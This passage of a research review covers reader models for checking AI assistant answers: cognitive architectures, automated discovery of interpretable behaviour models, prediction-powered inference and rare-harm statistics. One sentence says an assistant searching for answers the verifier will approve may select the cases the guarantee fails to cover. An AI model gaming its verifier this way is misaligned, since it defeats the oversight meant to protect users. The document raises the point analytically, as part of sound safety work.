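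The driver's full state has seven continuous variables, too many for a fine grid. Eiras and colleagues kept only position, speed, acceleration, lane and time, and compressed each lane change into a single step computed in advance. They state that the chain then captures every outcome of the driver model, if their formulas for the driver's decisions are right. The chance that the driver pulls out to overtake is exp(−αt), where t is the time gap to the car ahead. For a two-second gap, that is 37 percent if α is 0.5 and 14 percent if α is 1. They note that researchers could estimate α from data on a population of drivers. But a driver who overtakes far more readily than average would then get a guarantee meant for somebody else, as Ben did from the simulator that had learned the average. Eiras and colleagues also assume that the other car's movements are known in advance.

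The assistance system can make small corrections to the steering and acceleration, or it can give the driver a suggestion. A suggestion is a simple version of a chatbot's message, since it has an effect only through a person's decision. On the highway, the driver decides whether to stay in lane, change lane or slow down.

For *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) wrote a copilot for air taxis in Soar, built a program that translates Soar rules for a model checker, and verified that the copilot meets its requirements. In the proof, they assumed that the pilot responds whenever the copilot reports an unreliable sensor. This assumption let them prove that the aircraft keeps using a sensor if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. They concede that nobody can place requirements on a human, and they leave pilots who answer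 late or never to future work.

The display can enforce some of the assumptions, for instance by graying out the button for aborting a landing when the aircraft is not landing. An assistant has less control over what its user does. To help enforce the assumption that Ben reads the whole answer, a developer could make the app keep the answer open until he scrolls to the end, but the app cannot stop him from using the kitchen bin.

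### What the rules leave out

Cognitive architectures are attractive as reader models mainly because they build in human limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) makes this case for driving, where cognitive architectures predict specific failures caused by overload, inattention or memory interference. An automated car must be ready for these failures, just as a chatbot must be ready for users who misread or forget a warning. By contrast, assistant models that play people tend to know too much.

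But someone has to write the rules. The driver model works because researchers have studied for decades what drivers look at and decide, and because drivers have few choices. Even for steering, the same review describes writing rules by hand as a problem, and it reports a hybrid that pairs Soar with reinforcement learning for lane changes. Nobody has a comparable list of what patients do after reading that a tablet causes tiredness. In the toy model, the rule that Ben leaves the tablet in the box when no reason comes to mind is a guess, and an equally readable rule would have him swallow it out of habit.

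Open text is a harder obstacle because ACT-R's rules work on chunks, so the assistant's answer has to be converted into chunks before Ben can remember or forget it. "Tiredness is a known side effect" and "Yes, that tablet makes a lot of people exhausted" could become the same record, with "tablet" and "tiredness" in its slots, and the difference in tone would be lost.

Trust and changes of belief have received little attention. *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) comes closer than most work. It uses ACT-R to model people's strategies in a cooperation game with an AI partner that has a racial identity, but a strategy in one game is still very different from Ben's opinion of his doctor. Laird lists human capacities that neither architecture yet includes as standard, such as the feeling that a belief is familiar, a sense of how easily a thought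 comes, judgments of long stretches of time, and the quick appraisals that lead to emotions. Ben's response to being told he was right about the tiredness could involve all of them.

Language models could fill some of these gaps. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to generate Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. People could still read the rules, and a translator like the one for the air-taxi copilot could translate them for a model checker, but an expert would still have to decide whether they are true of people. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) instead uses Soar's division into memories and a decision procedure as a framework for agents built around a language model. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) reviews this development and emphasizes features of the older systems, such as typed impasses that lead to a substate.

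A hybrid reader could use a language model to turn the assistant's answer into chunks and ACT-R to calculate which of them Ben still remembers the next day. The first step would be the weak point, because a language model that reads more carefully than Ben does would store a warning he never took in. ACT-R would then calculate how long he remembers that warning, and the error would remain even though the calculation was correct. A guarantee based on this reader would be at Level 1, like its language model.

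### Prediction and explanation

Supporters of cognitive architectures think their models offer something that accuracy alone cannot. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), who include ACT-R co-developer Christian Lebiere, argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur predicts behavior without proposing any mechanism of thought behind it, and so leads away from a theory of the mind.

Orr and colleagues' main objection is that Centaur could easily learn data that a theory of memory should rule out. No serious theory lets memories become more available simply because time passes, or lets people remember long lists better than short ones. In ACT-R, if d is positive, base-level activation can only fall between encounters, so no choice of τ, s or F would fit data in which it rose. They add that if Centaur's predictions failed, nobody could tell whether the cause was the training data, the network design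 or particular parameters. ACT-R also specifies how long each step takes, with about 50 milliseconds for a rule and F · exp(−A) for a retrieval, while a response time from Centaur is only another piece of predicted text.

Orr and colleagues also criticize the comparison that made Centaur look strong, because none of the other models came from a cognitive architecture. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish whether such a model would have done better than Centaur. The 2024 primer on likelihood explains how to score an ACT-R model by the probability it gives to people's actual responses. Centaur's negative log-likelihood is based on the same quantity, so researchers could compare the two on tasks for which ACT-R models exist.

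A mechanism is most useful to a verifier when a text or reader differs from anything in the data, because the model's past accuracy is then a poor guide. Memory decay is a good reason to expect that Ben will forget a warning he read once, even if nobody has tested that warning. But ACT-R mostly rules out patterns in averages. Its retrieval formula never returns a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so on any given morning the model allows Ben either to remember the warning or to forget it. A sound reader model must rule out behaviors for a single person reading a single text, and the theory of memory does not do that.

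Orr and colleagues advise using Centaur where little depends on safety or reliability, or where the setting is stable and does not require extrapolation. They do suggest that it might help personalize prevention in medicine. Their advice would exclude using it to approve every answer an assistant gives to patients, because the stakes are high and each answer is new. An ACT-R model of Ben would face the same difficulty if its τ had been fitted to memory for word lists in a laboratory.

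## Using machine learning to find readable models of behavior

Psychologists write the rules of an ACT-R model by hand, and Centaur has no explicit rules to read. Several research groups now use software to search for the model instead. They start from records of people's choices and aim for an equation or a short program that predicts those choices about as well as a large neural network and that an expert can check line by line.

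### Networks with a theory built in

A researcher can keep the formula of an existing theory and let a network learn only its unknown parts. Many theories of risky choice give a lottery the value

V = Σᵢ π(pᵢ) · u(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a possible payoff, pᵢ is its probability, u is how much the payoff is worth to the person, and π is how much weight the person gives to the probability. If a network learns u and π from data, the result is two curves that anyone can plot. The researcher can then loosen the formula and see whether predictions improve.

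Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues took this approach in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), with about 13,000 choice problems. According to Oh and Gobet, the network Peterson and colleagues trained captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also learned the S-shaped u of prospect theory, in which each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, without having it built in. But the value people gave a payoff also depended on its context, so a formula that values each lottery separately misses this effect.

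### Scientific regret minimization

When a simple model gives a person's choice a low probability, either the model is missing something or the person did something unpredictable. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed a way to tell these apart in 2020, called *scientific regret minimization*. It uses a strong black-box predictor as a reference and computes, for each response y,

r = ln p_network(y) − ln p_simple(y).

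Suppose the simple model gave a response a probability of 20 percent. If the network also gave it 20 percent, r is zero and the response was probably noise. If the network gave it 90 percent, r is 1.5, so the response was predictable and the simple model should have done better. The researcher collects the responses with the largest r, looks for a pattern in them, adds it to the simple model and repeats the process.

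The reference usually needs a lot of data. In one study, researchers trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the board game four-in-a-row. Using the networks, they found that a model of how people search for moves failed in systematic ways that the raw data alone had not revealed.

The method can find only behavior that the reference predicts. If the simple model and the network both give Ben a 0.5 percent chance of stopping his tablets and he does stop, r is zero and his decision looks like noise.

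### From DeepSeek-R1's explanation to a formula

The paper that introduced Centaur includes a case study that uses Centaur as the reference. In the experiment, people judged which of two fictitious products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew that the experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. The original study had considered three strategies, all of which fit the formula

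P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ))),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are 1 if expert i approved product A or B and 0 if not, and β sets how consistently the person follows the strategy. With weights w of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the person weighs the experts by accuracy. With four equal weights, they count approvals. With weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, they follow the best expert who distinguishes between the products, a heuristic called *take-the-best*.

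The researchers gave participants' responses to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and asked it to explain them. One of its explanations was that people count approvals and follow the best expert if there is a tie. The researchers turned this rule into a formula and fitted it to each participant. They scored the models with the *Akaike information criterion*, AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability the model gives to the data. Lower scores are better. The new rule scored 181.7, which was better than the three original strategies but worse than Centaur's 72.5.

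They then inspected the ten responses with the largest r. In every one, the participant had chosen the product with fewer approvals because, it seemed, a better expert had approved it. So people did not use the best expert only to break ties. The researchers replaced the either-or rule with an average of the two heuristics, which gives expert i the weight

wᵢ = σ · (1/2)^(i−1) + (1 − σ),

where σ, between 0 and 1, is how far the person leans toward take-the-best. This model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

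In one trial, experts 1 and 4 approve product A, and experts 2, 3 and 4 approve product B. DeepSeek-R1's rule favors B because it has three approvals and A has two. With σ at 0.9, the model weights the four experts at 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21, in order. A then gets 1.21 and B gets 1.09, so the model favors A, as the participant did.

This model has two parameters for each person, while Centaur has 70 billion in total. Four yes-or-no ratings per product allow only 256 possible trials, so a verifier could check the model's prediction for every one. But people still did much of the work of finding the model, since they picked one of DeepSeek-R1's explanations and identified the pattern in the ten responses.

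Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, used Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, for those steps. In each of five rounds, Qwen received the current model's code and every response with r of at least 0.05, then wrote a new version of the model. They ran this ten times from each of the three original strategies. The best result scored 71.73, but the average was 80.72 with a standard deviation of 17.05, so a single run can do much worse than Centaur.

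### Networks small enough to plot

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps its memory as a set of numbers, one for each *unit*. Large networks have hundreds of units, but Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used few enough to see what each one did. They trained each network on a single animal or person in a reward-learning task. The network took the last action, its result and any reward as input, and gave the probability of each next action as output. On the animal tasks, networks with one to four units beat more than 30 classical models at predicting choices, and larger networks did no better.

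When there are two actions, a one-unit network's entire memory is equivalent to one number, its preference L = ln(P(A₁)/P(A₂)) for A₁ over A₂. In a simple task, the animal picks one of the two actions and is either rewarded or not, so a trial has four possible outcomes. Four curves therefore describe the entire model, one for each outcome, showing how much L changes from each starting value.

Plots of a two-unit network fitted to a monkey revealed a rule missing from the classical models. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen action moved toward the value of the other action. For example, a chosen action worth 0.8 would drift toward the other action's 0.3, whereas in standard models it drifts toward zero. The researchers added this rule to a standard learning model. The new model beat versions with the usual forgetting and nearly matched the two-unit network, so a short equation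 could replace the network with little loss.

These networks need 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before they beat classical models, but people in the human experiments completed only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues solved this by training a large "teacher" network on everybody, then training a small "student" network for each person to copy the teacher's probabilities for that person. The best students had 5 to 20 units, too many to plot in full, so the researchers summarized them with linear regressions. An auditor who relied on those regressions would be checking an approximation of the network. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* presents SPICE, a framework that fits recurrent networks to behavior and aims to produce short equations automatically.

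### Searching through programs

A language model can also write the candidate theories as computer code. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapts FunSearch, which combines a language model with an evolutionary algorithm. The language model writes variations on existing programs, the system scores each one by how well it predicts the recorded choices, and the next round starts from the best. On one reward-learning task performed by three species, the resulting programs outperformed the best existing model for each species.

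In a thread about the work, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), the researchers explain that they chose their final programs mostly for accuracy, although the search also produced programs that balanced accuracy and readability differently. An auditor might prefer a slightly less accurate program that is easier to check.

*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) presents GeCCo, which needs fewer rounds. The prompt contains a task description, data from some participants and a code template. The language model writes three models as Python functions, and the system fits them to a second group of participants and scores them with the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which is like AIC but usually penalizes extra parameters more. The next prompt includes the best model so far. After ten rounds,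 the researchers test the best model on a third group. Across four kinds of task, GeCCo's models matched or beat the best ones in the literature.

Readable models can also fit well for the wrong reasons. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks, and on each task only three of the five final models were valid. Some of the others used the participant's response to predict that same response, and some had choice probabilities that did not add up to one. Kwon and colleagues were testing their own rival system, DisCo, but anyone can verify these errors in the code.

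DisCo runs each candidate through automatic checks before scoring it. For example, it changes the data from later trials and rejects the model if an earlier prediction changes. It also bans negative indexing. In Python, the index −1 refers to the last item in a list, so a program could use a participant's final choice to predict their first. On a version of the two-step task, the search reached an average BIC of 221 with these checks and a step that removes redundant parameters. With neither, it reached 158, which looks much better but varied widely between runs. Many of those candidates also broke the rules, so an audit that starts with the best-scoring model could start with one that breaks them.

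### Several formulas for the same choices

GeCCo also found a model for the product experiment. Expert i's weight is their accuracy multiplied by dⁱ⁻¹, where d is a discount fitted to each person. Someone with a low d gives little weight to the later experts. GeCCo's model needs one number, while the best model in the literature needed four weights. The average BIC was 39.4 for GeCCo's model and 52.0 for the one in the literature.

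The two readable models describe different thought processes but can be almost impossible to tell apart. The table gives the weights for σ = 0.9 and d = 0.65 (values chosen for illustration), scaled so that the first weight is 1.

| Model | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two heuristics | 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Discounted accuracy | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

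With these weights, the models favor the same product in every one of the 256 possible trials where the ratings differ. If the experts were instead right 90, 89, 88 and 87 percent of the time, discounted accuracy would favor B in the trial described earlier. The average of heuristics would still favor A because it doesn't use those numbers. Nobody could have predicted this disagreement from the models' scores on the original experiment, and a verifier using the wrong model would give a wrong guarantee as soon as the experts changed.

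The Centaur team read their result as evidence that people combine heuristics instead of weighing all the ratings. But their final model is also a weighted sum of the ratings, with weights that fall more steeply than the experts' accuracy. A person who combines two heuristics makes the same choices as one who adds up the ratings with those weights, so the data cannot show which method people used.

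In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on harder material. They studied people's mistakes on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of colored grids. A language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle, and the researchers kept any edited program that produced exactly the person's wrong answer. They reproduced 49 percent of the mistakes they considered, with a median of two different programs for each distinct wrong answer. They state that the programs do not describe how people arrived at their rules.

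This work also bears on soundness. A nondeterministic model could allow every answer that a slightly edited program produces, which would be a readable list of possible mistakes. On these figures, it would leave out about half of the mistakes people actually made. (A wider search might find programs for some of the rest.)

### Whether the findings hold across studies

Some findings recur across methods and datasets. One is that subjects forget the value of options they do not choose. GeCCo's model of a task with two slot machines includes a parameter that shrinks the value of the option the person did not choose. DisCo's model of a three-option reversal task and the tiny network fitted to a monkey also shrink the values of unchosen options.

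The models from the same studies differ in another mechanism. GeCCo's model learns at different rates from good and bad surprises, as earlier models did. DisCo's uses a single rate and explains the differences between people by forgetting. Kwon and colleagues point out that their version makes a new prediction: after a swap, people should be slower to choose the newly profitable option the longer they have gone without choosing it. An experiment could test that, and such tests are the main way to find out whether a model has the right mechanism.

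The result also depends on which model the search starts from. On the two-step task, DisCo did much better when it started from an established model than from an almost empty one (221 against 241). On the memory task, the almost empty model was the better start (52 against 56), so starting from a good theory can also lead to a worse result.

### How far this reaches

Most of these successes involve a few options and numerical rewards or ratings. ARC is much richer, but LeGris and colleagues' method needs the person's answer before it can find a program, so it explains mistakes but does not predict them.

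No study described here produces a readable model of attitudes or of how people react to prose. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on nine studies in which programmers read code. Centaur matched the programmers' responses better than plain Llama did, which is a step toward modeling how people read, but the researchers did not derive a simpler model from it. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) is closer to the subject, but its cognitive models support a simulator that is still a language model.

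Regret minimization could in principle work on text if researchers had a strong reference model. Centaur is a doubtful reference outside the kinds of experiments it was trained on. The product experiment in the case study was one of those kinds, although its participants were not in the training set.

A researcher would also have to turn the text into features, for example by coding whether each answer about the tablet confirms that tiredness is a side effect, whether it mentions the pharmacist and whether it sounds reassuring. The researcher could then search for a formula over those features. As with ACT-R's chunks, the formula would miss any difference in wording that nobody had coded.

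Fitting the model to Ben is also a problem. Each person in the product experiment made 96 choices, enough to estimate σ. Ben might stop taking his tablets only once, and the verifier needs his parameters before he does.

In the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, the product model could reach Level 3 if experts audited it fully, but only for people judging two products from four ratings. Systems such as GeCCo resemble the Level 2 generator, which proposes explicit theories and weighs them, but they usually return only one theory. If a system kept both models of the product experiment and gave each a probability, a verifier could see that the models disagree when the experts in the experiment change, and could allow for both predictions.

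## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

A developer who can observe some real readers can estimate a text's effect on a group even with an inaccurate simulator. The developer measures the simulator's average error on the human sample and subtracts it from the simulator's forecast for everyone else. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this method, known as PPI, for any kind of machine-learned prediction, including predicted protein structures and classifications of galaxy photographs.

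### Subtracting the average error

Suppose a developer wants to know how many users stop taking their tablets after reading the plain answer about tiredness. From the profiles of 100,000 users, the simulator predicts that 3.0 percent will stop. The developer also picks 1,000 users at random, gives them the answer and follows them for a month. The simulator predicts that 3.2 percent of this sample will stop, and 4.2 percent do. Its prediction for the sample was 1.0 percentage point too low, so the corrected estimate for all users is 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0 percent.

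In general, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the N users nobody followed and the second over the n users in the human sample. The simulator's prediction for a user with profile x is f(x), and yᵢ is 1 if person i stopped and 0 if not. The prediction can also be a probability, which suits language models that state percentages better than they sample from them.

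The variance of the estimate is

V = σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N,

where σ²(f − Y) is the variance of the simulator's errors from person to person and σ²(f) is the variance of its predictions. The 95 percent confidence interval is θ̂ ± 1.96√V. With 100,000 simulated users the second term almost vanishes, so the precision depends on the errors. If the simulator and the person disagree in 2 percent of cases, 15 of the 1,000 people stopped when the simulator predicted they would not, and 5 did the reverse. The standard error, √V, is then 0.45 points.

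The human sample alone would give an estimate of 4.2 percent with a standard error of 0.63 points, so the correction improves precision about as much as doubling the sample would. The interval runs from 3.1 to 4.9 percent with the simulator and from 3.0 to 5.4 percent without it. If the specification allowed 5 percent of users to stop, a verifier that required the whole interval to lie below the limit would approve the answer only if the simulator were used. Relying on the simulator alone would be much worse, because its 100,000 predictions give a narrow interval of 2.9 to 3.1 percent that excludes both of the other estimates.

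The corrected interval stays valid however bad the simulator is, because the formula adds the simulator's average prediction for one group of users and subtracts its average for the other. Both groups come from the same population, so the two averages are equal in expectation and cancel, leaving the true rate. If the simulator predicted that everyone would stop, the corrected estimate would be 100 − (100 − 4.2) = 4.2 percent, which is the human result. The interval relies on a normal approximation that needs a reasonably large sample. A proof would need an interval that holds for samples of any size, and Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions that do.

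### Tuning how much the simulator counts

A bad simulator can still make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight λ:

θ̂(λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ + λ · [(1/N) Σⱼ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)].

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulator. The best weight for an average is

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(f)),

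which the developer estimates from the data. It is close to 1 when the predictions follow people's behavior closely and 0 when they are unrelated to it. In the example it comes to about 0.87, which gives an estimate of 4.03 percent.

The table compares four simulators for the same 1,000 people, of whom 42 stopped. The first three predict the same overall rates as in the example. The second correlates with real people as strongly as Peng and colleagues found their digital twins did on average.

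| Simulator | Disagreements in 1,000 cases | Standard error, original method | Standard error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 20 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Correlation of 0.197 with real people | 57 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Picks the people who stop at random | 71 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Predicts that nobody stops | 42 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The original method helps here only if the simulator and the person disagree in fewer than about 40 cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with large samples the tuned method is never worse than the human sample alone, which gives 0.63 here, and they found this essentially true in their experiments. But tuning helps little with a simulator as weak as the twins, so the 20 disagreements in the example are optimistic.

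### Mixed samples of people and simulations

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, turned the method into a way of planning experiments. They treat human participants as the gold standard and simulated ones as observations that may or may not carry information. A researcher first estimates how well the simulator tracks people, then works out how many of each to use. Their measure of the benefit is the *effective sample size*, the number of people who would give the same precision without a simulator. For an average and the best λ, it follows from the variance in *PPI++*:

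n_eff = n / (1 − ρ² · N/(n + N)),

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and real outcomes. In the example ρ is about 0.73, so 1,000 people are worth about 2,100. With the twins' 0.197 they are worth 1,040. Doubling the sample takes a correlation of about 0.71 even if the simulated answers are free and unlimited.

Real results are much closer to the twins than to the example. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. In the formula for an average, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. The paper also cites Krsteski and colleagues, who used 100 human responses from each of two large social surveys and gained up to 14 percent. By comparison, the method in the first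 PPI paper needed 189 labeled galaxies instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

Hullman and colleagues think better language models will help only up to a point, because people are hard to predict. The same person often gives different answers to the same question on different days. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional model whose correlation was below 0.29, and even a simulator that good would add at most 9 percent to the sample.

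If ρ is 0.2, the formula implies that simulated answers save money only when each one costs less than about 1 percent of a human answer. A short online survey might not meet that condition if every prompt includes a long personal profile. The tablet study would meet it easily, because following someone for a month to see whether they take their tablets costs far more than a prompt, but the gain would still be about 4 percent.

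### Comparing two versions of an answer

If the developer wants to know whether adding a line about ringing the pharmacist helps, it needs the difference between the stopping rates with and without that line. A simulator can get this difference wrong even if its average error is zero. Suppose it predicts 0.3 points too many people stopping after the plain answer and 0.3 points too few after the longer one. Its average over both answers is correct, but it exaggerates the benefit of the extra line by 0.6 points.

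Hullman and colleagues describe a related result from Egami and colleagues, who ran a regression using predictions that were right 90 percent of the time in place of human labels. The estimate was off by roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. Even accurate predictions gave these poor results because their errors were related to the variable under study.

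The solution is to assign people to the two answers at random, correct the simulator's estimate for each answer separately, and subtract one corrected estimate from the other. Van Loon and Kanopka develop estimators for such experiments in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*. Their software package, *mixedsubjects* (2026), includes seven estimators and calculates how to divide a budget between people and predictions.

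Simulating more answers cannot remove a simulator's bias without a human sample to correct it. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a test that rejects a model if its estimated bias is at least as large as the smallest effect the researcher cares about. If that effect is the pharmacist line lowering the rate of stopping from 1.6 to 1.2 percent, a simulator fails when its estimated bias in the difference is 0.4 percentage points or more, however many users it simulates.

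### How many people a simulator can replace

Another way to measure a simulator is to count how many of its answers a researcher can use before the result becomes falsely precise. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a question to which 40 percent of people but 60 percent of simulated people would answer yes. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include 40 percent, but with about 18 or more it no longer is.

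Their method uses questions for which real answers exist. For each question, they build a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers and check whether it contains the average human answer. They make each interval about as wide as it would be with only k/C answers, where C is a fixed number (2 in their experiments). They then choose the largest k such that the intervals rarely miss the human average at that k or any smaller one. With this k, they estimate that the simulator represents k/C real people.

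Huang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. On 385 questions from US opinion surveys, GPT-4o did best, and its answers were about as informative as those of 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models predicted how many pupils would answer correctly, none was as informative as more than about 20 people. Newer models may do better, but 58 people are far too few to check that no more than 1 percent of readers stop taking the tablet, and checking for rarer harms would take even more.

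This number is different from the *equivalent sample size* in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026), which is the amount of human data a conventional model would need to train on to predict as well as the language model. The Columbia twins' match with a model trained on 180 people is a figure of the second kind. It measures how well the twins predict individual answers, so it does not show that they could replace 180 people when estimating an average.

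### What the human sample has to be like

PPI does not assume that the simulator is accurate, but it does assume, among other things, that the simulator has not learned from the human sample. If the developer fine-tunes the simulator on the 1,000 users until it reproduces what each of them did, its measured error is zero and the correction disappears, even though the simulator may still be wrong about everyone else. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the intervals are then too narrow. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a remedy for developers who have no other training data. They divide the sample into parts, train on all but one, measure the error on the part left out, and repeat this for each part.

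The people in the sample also have to come from the same population as the users in the forecast. Volunteers who agree to have their tablets counted for a month are probably more careful with medicine than users who refuse, so the simulator's error could differ between the two groups. Hullman and colleagues point to methods that reweight the sample to allow for such differences. These methods depend on a good model of either who takes part or how people respond.

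Errors in the human data carry over into the corrected estimate. If a third of the people who stopped claim they are still taking the tablets, the developer records 2.8 percent instead of 4.2, and the corrected estimate falls to 2.6. Prescription records or pill counts would be better than a questionnaire, though they are slower and more expensive to collect.

A human sample large enough to measure the simulator's error well may also be large enough to answer the question without the simulator. Hullman and colleagues give this as a reason to skip the correction when the gain is small. They think the correction may be worthwhile where precision matters a great deal and budgets are limited, as in health interventions.

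### What the guarantee covers

The verifier in the medicine example requires K(stopped | s, x) to stay under the limit for every state s in which a user needs the tablet. PPI gives a weaker guarantee, however precise its estimate is, because it covers only the average of that probability over a population of users, for texts that people in the sample have read.

A low average can hide a reader at high risk, as the 0.5 percent average did with Ben, and correcting the simulator does not change that. The developer could correct it separately for people like Ben, but if they are one user in ten, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 100 of them. The standard error of their estimated rate would be about 2.2 percentage points without a simulator, and not much smaller with a weak one. Even a precise estimate would give the group's rate, which could differ from Ben's own risk.

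The corrected overall rate can also hide a dangerous answer. If the sample covers many different answers, and one in fifty leads a quarter of its readers to stop taking their tablets, that answer adds only half a percentage point to the overall rate. Correcting the simulator separately for each answer would find it, but would require a human sample for every answer. The people in those samples have to read an answer before anyone knows how dangerous it is, and in the worked example 42 of them stopped taking their tablets.

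Testing every reply is feasible if the assistant picks from a fixed list of approved answers, such as 200 standard replies at a bank or hospital. With 95 percent intervals, about ten of the 200 would be expected to miss the true rate, so the developer should use a stricter level. Hullman and colleagues describe an approach by Manning and Horton that needs fewer tests. It defines a finite set of scenarios and tests a random selection of them. This gives a valid estimate of the simulator's accuracy across the whole set, even if the simulator is biased or has memorized some of the scenarios. But the estimate is again an average, so an untested reply could be far worse.

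An assistant that writes a new answer for each user has no such list. The correction for the plain answer about tiredness may not hold for a version with a joke in it. Spotify's article *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* discusses a similar problem in experiments that show different versions of a product to random groups of users. A company can check whether simulated users gave the right result in past experiments, but it cannot verify that they will do so for a new change, and the assumption that they will becomes less plausible the more the change differs from earlier ones. A simulator is therefore hardest to trust on new texts unlike those already tested with people, which is where it would save the most work.

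The method of Huang and colleagues also covers new questions that resemble the ones used for calibration. It guarantees that the interval contains the human average for, say, 95 percent of such questions. It does not identify the other 5 percent, and an assistant that searches for answers the verifier will approve may choose from them more often than it would by chance.

The human sample also goes out of date. The 4.0 percent estimate describes the users the developer followed that month. If a news story later makes people more nervous about the tablet, the developer has to follow a new sample to estimate the new rate.

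## Testing simulators on rare harmful reactions

A sample of 1,000 people can be used to correct a simulator's forecast of a reaction that 4 percent of them have, but it will usually include nobody with the most harmful reactions. Suppose one reader in 100,000 takes the answer about tiredness as proof that their doctor is poisoning them. About one in a hundred samples of 1,000 would include such a reader. In the other 99, the simulator could miss this reaction entirely without lowering its score.

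### What it proves to see no cases

Suppose n people read a text, and each independently has a probability p of reacting harmfully. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time satisfies

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If none of 1,000 readers reacts harmfully, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 readers with no harmful reactions. If one of them reacts harmfully, the number needed rises to about 474,000.

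The rule counts separate people whose outcomes somebody has checked. A thousand messages from one user count as little more than one person, and simulated readers do not count.

Reactions this rare still matter in a large service. If one user in a million reacts harmfully each week, a service with 1.2 billion weekly users harms 1,200 people a week. (ChatGPT has more than 900 million, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, from October 2026.) Ruling out that rate requires observing three million people. That many people use a service of that size in under half an hour, but its operator rarely learns what happened to them afterward.

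### What is known about base rates

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that, among users active in a given week, 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These categories overlap. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate for psychosis or mania came to about 560,000 people, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, and the estimate for suicidal planning or intent came to 1.2 million.

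OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem with the help of clinicians and used a detection system to flag matching conversations. It calls the results initial estimates that may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on rare events. Suppose 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 80 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 560 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The measured rate would be 0.16 percent, more than twice the true rate of 0.07 percent. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between finding more cases and wrongly flagging other users, but does not publish its system's error rates.

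These figures count people in a vulnerable state, many of whom were probably in it before they opened the app. A reader model has to predict what a particular answer does to someone in that state. Suppose 1 percent of the users with signs of psychosis or mania would take the answer about tiredness as proof of poisoning, and nobody else would. The rate across all users is then 7 in a million, which is within an overall limit of 1 in 100,000, but the risk to users with those signs is 1 percent, a thousand times that limit.

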